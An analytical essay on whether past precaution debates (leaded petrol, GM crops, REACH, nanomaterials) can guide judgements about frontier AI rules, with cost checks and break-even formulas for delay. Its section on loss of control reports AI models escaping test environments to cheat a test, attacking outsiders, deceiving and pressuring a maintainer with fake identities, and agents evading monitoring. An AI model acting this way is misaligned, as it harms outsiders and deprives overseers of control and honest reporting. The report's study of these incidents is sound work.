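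In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. Anyone who warns of this danger should explain which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a somewhat better model would result in military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These questions are fair, and they apply equally to claims that an American lead would bring safety.

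The older trade argument was easier to test and answer because economists could count factories and imports, and the EU could apply REACH to foreign chemicals at the border. No import rule protects a country from a rival's military use of AI, though an international agreement might. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, said on American television that he hoped people in China would reach the same conclusion about slowing down. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) notes that China is pursuing its own AI rules, which counts against the assumption that it would never restrain its companies, but judges global cooperation unlikely before major incidents.

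### A technology that few outsiders can inspect

In the earlier disputes, independent scientists could usually examine the product. Patterson measured lead in the environment with his own methods, and university laboratories could buy GM maize and feed it to rats. Frontier AI developers keep their strongest models on their own computers and do not sell some of them. According to VandeHei and Allen, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models inside those companies are now too dangerous to release. University researchers cannot check whether they are right without the companies' permission.

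Leaded petrol is the nearest precedent, but Kehoe used his privileged position to reassure people, while some of those with privileged access today are giving warnings. Warnings are harder to explain as ordinary self-interest, though those who allege capture try to. Either way, the public has to rely on what companies and the evaluators they invite disclose, and the dispute over METR is partly about whether anyone can be both well informed and independent.

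Outsiders can study models that developers release for download. Erickson estimates that these are about four months behind the best closed models. If that is right, independent researchers can examine many of the closed models' abilities soon after they appear, but not the newest ones or how a company uses its models internally.

This gives Sacks a reason unrelated to profit to defend downloadable models. In July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objected to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by theft because American developers build on them, and said the label would "put a dagger through the heart" of open development in the United States. He was concerned about competition, but restricting these models would also leave independent scientists with less to test.

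### Old arguments on the side of precaution

Supporters of precaution also reuse old arguments. Hirschman devoted a chapter to the habits of reformers, who often argue that disaster is imminent unless society acts at once. Castro and McLaughlin quote Elon Musk, who in 2017 called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and on other occasions spoke of "summoning the demon" and of "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Coxon said in 2026 that the industry was "gambling with our lives". These warnings resemble earlier ones about grey goo in tone and purpose. Opponents of precaution use such images too. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen thought AI could lead to a paradise without labour or to authoritarian rule.

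The comparison with nuclear weapons is also old. Bill Joy made it in 2000, in the essay that spread the fear of grey goo. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

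The comparison with nuclear weapons matters because even Castro and McLaughlin accepted precaution where a mistake could be catastrophic. It gives some support to the idea that rivals can agree on limits, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War, but it is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. Governments negotiated about nuclear weapons after seeing two of them destroy Japanese cities, whereas an escape of AI from human control on that scale is still a prediction. Inspectors can also measure enriched uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to predict what a model will do.

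Dramatic warnings can draw attention away from smaller dangers that are easier to study. Lofgren made this complaint about SB 1047, and it has some support from nanotechnology, where Drexler's imagined machines distracted Reynolds from the particles already on sale. But the need to address a nearer danger does not make a speculative one less likely, and a government can work on both.

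## Claims against AI rules that can already be checked

Most arguments about AI rules concern events that have not happened, but some people have made predictions that name a law, a sum of money or a date. Enough time has passed to check a few of these predictions, though several concern laws that politicians vetoed, softened or postponed.

### The cost of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing students, hiring workers and controlling borders. Companies that supply systems for these uses must document them, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for checking their own work. That July, Mueller (2021) forecast in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over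 five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, the think tank behind the 2019 list of ten objections.

The calculation used a study for the Commission by CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, which had estimated that complying could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17 per cent. CEPS complained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17 per cent to all European investment in AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent. At 17 per cent, a cost of €31 billion implies total investment of about €182 billion. The table shows how the cost changes if only part of that investment goes into high-risk systems.

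| Share of investment in high-risk systems | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller's apparent assumption) | €31 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 10% (CEPS's assumption) | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion |

Even the lower figures may be too high, because the 17 per cent applies to a company that does not already do any of the required work. Most developers test their products for accuracy whether or not the law requires it.

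Mueller also put the cost to a small firm with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. It suspected that Mueller had added the two highest figures. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, then argued that €400,000 would cut the profits of an average small European firm by 40 per cent. That is correct for a firm with an annual profit of €1 million, but only in the first year, since most of the cost is for setting up the system.

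The Commission's own estimate was probably too low. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of quality management systems because they believed most AI companies already had them. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) criticizes Mueller's report but also notes that the Commission excluded some costs its consultants had counted.

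Mueller's centre expected the costs to exceed €10 billion a year by 2025, Tech Monitor reported. The forecast was wrong about the date, because the high-risk duties had not begun by then. The Act as adopted in 2024 set most of them to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody can yet measure what the duties cost. The predicted fall in investment is just as hard to check, because spending on AI rose sharply everywhere after the release of ChatGPT.

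Newer estimates for small firms are no lower. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives a starting cost of about €200,000 a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. These are also forecasts, and the magazine's headline still uses Mueller's €31bn total.

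Opponents were right that the EU was not ready. Companies were supposed to follow about 35 technical standards, most of which would be finished only a few months before the duties began. Adopting one standard can take 6 to 12 months. The OECD article called for a delay of at least a year, and legislators granted 16 months for most high-risk uses.

### Whether developers would leave California

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI sent a letter predicting that SB 1047 would drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, the bill would have required developers to have safety plans, test their largest models for catastrophic risks before release, and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe its effects.

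A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to test models before release or to be able to shut them down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed in San Francisco, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This shows that a state can regulate frontier AI lightly without driving away its leading developers, but the letter concerned a stricter bill, so its prediction remains unresolved. The prediction was never very plausible, because the stricter bill would have covered any company doing business in California, as its author, Senator Scott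 Wiener, pointed out. As with REACH, a developer could not have escaped the rules by moving away.

### Loss of control as science fiction

When Andreessen dismissed killer software as something from films in 2023, and Lofgren called the risks behind SB 1047 hypothetical in 2024, nobody had reported an AI model attacking outsiders against its operators' wishes. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had done so, breaking out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described this as "a shift from theory to reality".

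A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. It had asked seven models to break into a simulated network, across 122 runs in total. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake identities to pressure the maintainer and, when someone objected, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

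AISI had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But the model attacked real targets in some runs with correct instructions too, and nobody had told it to deceive people.

One possible excuse is that the model thought it was playing a game, since its written reasoning called the people it targeted "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the attack in a simulation. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they inserted, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person,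 but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked frequently, although they answered that attacking would cause harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently towards real people, which limits what any simulation can prove. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

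OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when a research model that should have been offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a question (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In October the company announced that it had resumed training, without internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

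These cases refute the claim that AI acts against its operators' wishes only in films. They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. SB 1047 was about mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and none of these incidents came close. AISI also concluded that the model attacked people to finish its assigned task. Andreessen could therefore still say that no software has come to life, but the malicious code could harm anyone who installed it.

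The behaviour may also be rare outside particular test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models got into real outside systems. A search of about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access found three of them, or one in 47,000. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one run in five, though AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found nothing else as severe, but it used Claude to review the suspicious ones, and its first search had missed the fourth case.

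### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evidence on deliberate misuse is mixed. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge that most people lack to carry out large biological attacks. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim two years later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

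The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what the warning implied. But a trial can easily miss a moderate effect when so few people finish, and the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The models tested are also well over a year old. Amodei's warning looks premature for 2025, and the three years have now passed without a known attack of this kind. However, he was describing what would happen without safeguards, and developers have since added some.

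Warnings about computer crime have held up better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations publicly. More companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the signatories on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Those zeros may exaggerate the failure, because a company that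 guards its models well without describing how would also score zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered 12 such policies in 2025. The elements they share include conditions under which a company would stop developing a model.

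OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused again in September. Both pauses came after models had already got out, and in August the company admitted that its safety rules were outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was slower to tell the people affected when one of its agents got past restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics. This happened in June, but the authorities did not hear of it until September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

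Published policies also reveal little about whether safeguards work. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reports that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to this stage for its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

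Such findings help explain why companies have allowed outside assessments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The assessors can publish their conclusions, but both companies can remove confidential details.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 added outside auditors but is still voluntary. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so it is too early to say whether they will. The government already had a voluntary process for reviewing new models but had not published the details, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

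OpenAI no longer argues that voluntary measures are enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, says developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements, citing the company's own incidents. Such rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request is not purely an admission of failure.

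### Warnings that failed or came early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download GPT-2 from then on, so the staged release cannot be the reason no serious harm followed.

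The warning about spam, scams and impersonation was wrong for GPT-2, but people do use later models for all three. The mistake did little harm, because researchers waited nine months for a program with few practical uses, and some built their own copies in the meantime.

The flood of AI-generated misinformation that many people expected around the 2024 elections also did not come. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, which AI would make easier to produce, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That December, Meta reported that AI-generated material had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers miss some fakes.

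In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. They called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The laboratories carried on, and no such loss of control has occurred in the years since. But the letter gave no date by which it might happen, so the warning is as hard to check as Trump's assurance that such things won't happen.

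## How much this record should count when judging claims about frontier AI

When nobody can yet check a claim about AI, people often judge it by how similar claims turned out. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* answers warnings about AI by citing earlier warnings of disaster. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against the human race surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Neither disaster happened. Supporters of precaution can reply that the warnings about leaded petrol and CFCs were right.

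In 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised arguments from past false alarms on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after someone had compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, so a single example is almost no evidence about the next alarm. The argument needs evidence that false alarms outnumber the dangers people wrongly ignored, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this. (Mazur's list of 31 warnings comes closest, and slightly more than half of those were valid.) Alexander found the same weakness on the other side, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI.

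The failure of past predictions of human extinction also doesn't show how large the danger was, because only survivors can check them, and so every prediction whose date has passed will have failed. Ehrlich's forecast does not have this problem, since people would have survived to record it if it had come true.

### When a track record is evidence

An argument should change someone's mind only if people make it more often when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact:

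odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (how often people make the argument when the product is dangerous ÷ how often they make it when the product is safe)

Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and its maker says that nobody has shown any harm. If makers say this about 95 per cent of both dangerous and safe products, the chance of danger is still 10 per cent. If independent laboratories test so thoroughly that makers can say it about only 5 per cent of dangerous products, but still 95 per cent of safe ones, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

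The argument "nobody has proved it, so it is false" can therefore be worthless or nearly decisive. Logic textbooks call it a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, but *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Monsanto was about as confident that weeds would not adapt, which turned out to be wrong, as it was that its food was safe. Outsiders could learn little from the company's confidence and much more from the feeding studies.

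A record of past errors is most useful when the causes of those errors persist. Companies have often overestimated the cost of rules because they assumed they would comply using methods they already had, and an AI company estimating the cost of an audit may well do the same. American fuel companies forecast price rises two to six times larger than the actual ones, so it is reasonable to suspect that an AI company's estimate is also at least twice the true figure. The record is much weaker evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because that depends on what the systems can do and how people control them.

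### A break-even rule for delay

Even someone who doubts a warning may want to wait if waiting is cheap. Suppose a technology would bring benefits for N years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. Waiting T years costs T years of benefits. If waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by r, it saves r × N years of benefits on average, so it pays when

r > T/N

With N = 100, a one-year delay pays if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, for example from 5 per cent to below 4. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, because the lost year would have been worth something only if the catastrophe had not happened.)

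In November 2026, Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Customers could use the new model in the meantime, but a separate wait for each model could add up to a longer delay. Lifland modelled applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027. The median estimate was that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay white-collar automation by about four weeks if the company kept it up.

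| Delay to the benefits | Reduction in risk needed if N = 100 |
|---|---|
| One year | 1 percentage point |
| 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 0.29 to 0.42 points |
| 90 days | 0.25 points |
| 60 days | 0.16 points |
| Four weeks (Lifland's estimate for a wait of 14 days) | 0.08 points |

These thresholds are low, but a delay with few downsides may also achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85. The rule gives the reduction a delay must achieve to be worthwhile, but it can't be used to determine whether two weeks of safety work would achieve it.

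Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. In the second of the two essays, Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, and he rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with those odds fixed. If they were fixed, no delay would be worthwhile.

The rule also shows when to stop waiting. With N = 100, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent. If safety work removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers it by only 0.4 points, so waiting is not worthwhile. If it removes a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile for seven years. If it removes half, waiting is worthwhile for four years, because little risk is left after that.

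In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds the same pattern in more detailed models of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Launching early is best when safety progress is very fast or very slow, and the best delay is longest when progress is in between. Most of the best delays last from a few months to a few years. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. It is therefore often best to develop the system quickly and then pause before using it widely.

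If Bostrom is right about this, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Amodei's waiting period comes after training, when there is a finished model to examine, whereas Anthropic recently paused before training, by postponing a run for six weeks. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continued.

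### How exaggeration and rivals change the answer

If someone doubles the estimated benefit of every year of AI, the break-even point stays the same, because the delay and the catastrophe both become twice as costly. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy everything people would have had without AI. If AI's yearly benefit is b times the value of a year of life without it, a delay pays when

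r > (T/N) × b/(b + 1)

| AI's yearly benefit, compared with life without AI | Reduction needed for a one-year delay if N = 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 0.91 points |
| Equal | 0.50 points |
| One tenth as large | 0.09 points |

Someone who expects AI to add ten times the value of ordinary life, when it will add only a tenth, will therefore require a delay to achieve ten times as much as it should have to. Forecasts of benefits have been wrong by this much before. The trillion-dollar market forecast for nanotechnology was about 40 times BCC Research's later figure. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and nobody can yet tell whether that claim is more accurate.

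In Bostrom's simplest model, the risk worth accepting from superintelligence depends heavily on the promised benefit. The model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they can't be used to argue against a 90-day wait.

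Counting lives gives a similar answer to counting years. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, or 15 million in 90 days. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, and a 90-day delay postponed this by 90 days. The delay would then lead to about 15 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. Waiting would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.02 points would be enough.

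People also disagree about how much the distant future matters. If each year's benefits count for 3 per cent less than those of the year before, 100 years of benefits are worth about as much as 32 undiscounted years, and a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would count far more years of benefits, and could justify waiting decades for a small gain in safety.

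Inflated estimates of compliance costs also raise the threshold. Suppose a company says a rule would delay its products by 90 days and waste the equivalent of a year's benefits. The rule would then have to lower the risk by 1.25 points. If the company's estimate of the waste is three times too high, as Cefic's forecast for REACH probably was, the true threshold is about 0.6 points.

A delay may no longer be worthwhile if a rival does not wait. Suppose a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if the leading country stayed ahead, but there is a one in ten chance that a less careful rival overtakes it and raises the risk by five points. The average reduction is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, which is enough to justify a 90-day delay but not a year. If the chance of being overtaken is one in five, the delay raises the risk by 0.2 points. Forethought's *Short Timelines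 Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that more time would help society prepare, but that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future, a loss this calculation leaves out.

A rival can also learn from restraint what to work on. In 1939 Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that such papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act. A public rule with an offer to negotiate carries less of this danger than a secret one, because the rival has less to guess.

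### Whether the earlier technologies are a fair comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate a new one. The debates over chemicals, reactors, GM crops and nanomaterials resemble the one over frontier AI in who takes part and what they argue, but what could go wrong is much less similar.

| Technology | Can people reverse it? | How fast it spreads | Worst case | Possible benefit |
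|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol and CFCs | Lead in blood falls within years, but CFCs stay in the air for decades | Decades | Worldwide loss of most of the ozone layer | Useful, but replaceable |
| Nuclear power | Owners can close a plant, but some land stays contaminated for decades | About ten years per plant | A large region | Far fewer deaths than from coal |
| GM crops | Farmers can change seed, but genes and resistant weeds can spread | Years | Disputed | Larger harvests and less insecticide |
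| Nanomaterials | Factories can stop, but some fibres stay in the lungs | Years | A disease like that from asbestos | Modest so far |
| Frontier AI | A company can withdraw its own model, but not copies that others have downloaded | Minutes to copy | Disputed, up to human extinction | Disputed, up to cures for most major diseases |

The difference in speed matters most for arguments about learning from mistakes. *More or less precaution?*, David Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, describes three chemicals that regulators acted on quickly once doctors or victims had noticed four to seven cases of rare cancer or lost fertility. Those cases were the first sign of much wider harm, but acting on them protected people who would otherwise have been exposed later. AI has also produced early warnings, including the attacks on outside systems in July 2026. But if a model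 became much more capable within months, the first serious failure might not be small.

Gee thinks precaution matters most where people know little compared with what they do not know, as with any new technology. This is a reason to take more care with AI than with a familiar pesticide. But nobody can measure ignorance, and the same reasoning would have applied to GM crops in 1996. Governments can at least reduce ignorance by funding research. The European Union spent only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their hazards.

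Recombinant DNA, the technique for combining genes from different organisms, may be a closer match to frontier AI than any of the four, because biologists feared that something they had made could multiply by itself. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that after the scientists' voluntary halt, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board that met twice a week through the autumn of 1976. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, with regular inspections. Cambridge then became a leading centre of the biotechnology industry. The strict rules did not prevent that success, but a single case is not enough to conclude that they helped, especially in a city that is home to Harvard and MIT.

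### Taleb and colleagues on ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the most uncompromising argument for giving past experience little weight. They limit strong precaution to the risk of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. They accept ordinary comparisons of cost and benefit for local harm, but argue that ruin is in effect an infinite loss, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

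They also argue that small risks add up. If an action carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin each time, and people repeat it n times, the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, taken independently 10,000 times, gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Surviving the early rounds is weak evidence of safety, as it is in Russian roulette.

They thought governments could judge small amounts of nuclear power by costs and benefits, because researchers had studied its dangers well and an accident would harm a region but not the world. They wanted severe limits on GM crops, because altered genes can spread to wild plants and nearly everyone eats maize. They called the claim that GM crops would prevent famine "a deceitful strategy", and thought even Golden Rice was not worth the unknown risks.

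Their view of nuclear harm has held up, but their view of GM crops has not fared well. By their own reasoning, however, no number of years without a disaster could refute it. Farmers have grown GM crops for about 30 years. If the chance of a worldwide disaster had been 10 per cent a year, the probability of 30 years without one would have been 4 per cent, but at 1 per cent a year it would have been 74 per cent. The years without a disaster are therefore evidence against a large annual risk, but hardly any evidence against a small one.

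Studies of how the harm was supposed to happen provide better evidence against them. They warned that altered plants might poison the people who ate them, but researchers have looked for this and found no sign of it. They also warned that herbicide-tolerant crops would lead farmers to spray more, and that warning has been more accurate. Resistant weeds spread, and there is worrying evidence about babies born near or downstream of the fields. But this harm is regional, and governments can reduce it by restricting a herbicide. Under the paper's own classification, it calls for ordinary risk management.

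Taleb and colleagues mistakenly treated the spread of a gene as if it were the spread of a disaster. A gene for surviving glyphosate can travel a long way and still do little harm where nobody sprays it. Their assumption of infinite losses hid the mistake, because when a loss is infinite, it doesn't matter whether its probability is one in ten or one in a trillion. The method also fails when every option carries some chance of ruin, because choosing between infinite losses requires knowing which is more likely. Bostrom argues, for example, that advanced AI could protect humanity from other threats to its survival, so forgoing it also carries a risk.

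Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They base this on the general view that the risk is not zero, and on the size and permanence of the harm. Requiring only a risk above zero is too weak a test, because GM crops would have passed it too. A stronger test requires a description of each step by which the harm would spread, and evidence that the steps can happen.

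AI does better on that test than GM crops did. Software can copy itself, millions of computers are connected, and models have already broken out of test environments and attacked outsiders. Nobody has shown the later steps, in which a model keeps control of enough machines, money or people to prevent anyone from stopping it. The probability of catastrophe is therefore very uncertain, but researchers can test for the particular abilities those steps would require.

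### Two objections to relying on the record

One objection is that none of the earlier technologies threatened everyone, so their record understates the need for care. CFCs came closest, but their damage was slow enough that the world could wait 14 years for DuPont to act and still recover. People have corrected mistakes of that size, but that is poor evidence that they could correct a much larger and faster one.

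The number of false alarms worth accepting also depends on the stakes. If a precaution gives up one year of benefits and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that destroys 100 years of them, it is worth taking as long as more than one such alarm in 100 is true. So even if Wildavsky was right that most alarms are false, precautions against frontier AI could still be sensible. But the size of a possible catastrophe does not make it more likely. The record contains no example of a technology escaping human control and killing everyone, so we cannot use it to estimate the probability of that happening.

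Opponents of precaution object that restrictions can last for decades after the evidence has changed. Germany's 2011 halt for its older reactors was supposed to last three months but became permanent. Europe still has special rules for GM crops, and the Philippine ban on Golden Rice came after more than 20 years of research. Officials seldom get blamed for the benefits a restriction prevents, though they do get blamed for disasters they allowed.

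The break-even rule can account for this danger. Suppose a 90-day wait has a one in 20 chance of turning into a ten-year freeze. The average delay is then about nine months, so the wait has to lower the risk by 0.73 points instead of 0.25. Amodei's proposal carries this danger because it would let an agency extend the wait substantially. Legislators could limit the problem by making each extension expire unless the agency publishes new evidence for it. The biologists' halt of 1974 ended partly because its organisers had arranged a meeting to decide what should replace it.

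The objection is stronger against an indefinite ban. As computers and methods improve, training a given model gets cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch more and more people. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that two critics of a long ban, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, fear it would need a global police state. The article also considers Scott Alexander's worries about a future without AI progress, and argues that problems such as weak economic growth and engineered diseases don't bring the chance of death or dystopia within 100 years close to 50%. That may be right, but a ban could still do more harm than good without leading to dystopia.

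A product can also stay permitted after the evidence no longer supports it. American officials let companies sell leaded petrol in 1926 after a seven-month study, and did not order large cuts in its lead content until the 1970s. A rule that nobody has to review is likely to stay in place whether it is too strict or too lax.

### Questions for people who make the six claims about AI

| Claim | Question |
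|---|---|
| Most alarms are false | Who chose the past alarms on your list, and did they choose them before the outcomes were known? |
| No harm has been shown | What test would have found the harm by now, and did anyone independent run it on the newest models? |
| An accident is too unlikely to matter | What is the probability per year, and which kinds of failure did you leave out? |
| Rules will ruin the industry or drive it abroad | Which draft of the rule did you cost, and could a company escape it by moving? |
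| Delay costs lives | When would the benefit have reached people without the rule, and what else was holding it up? |
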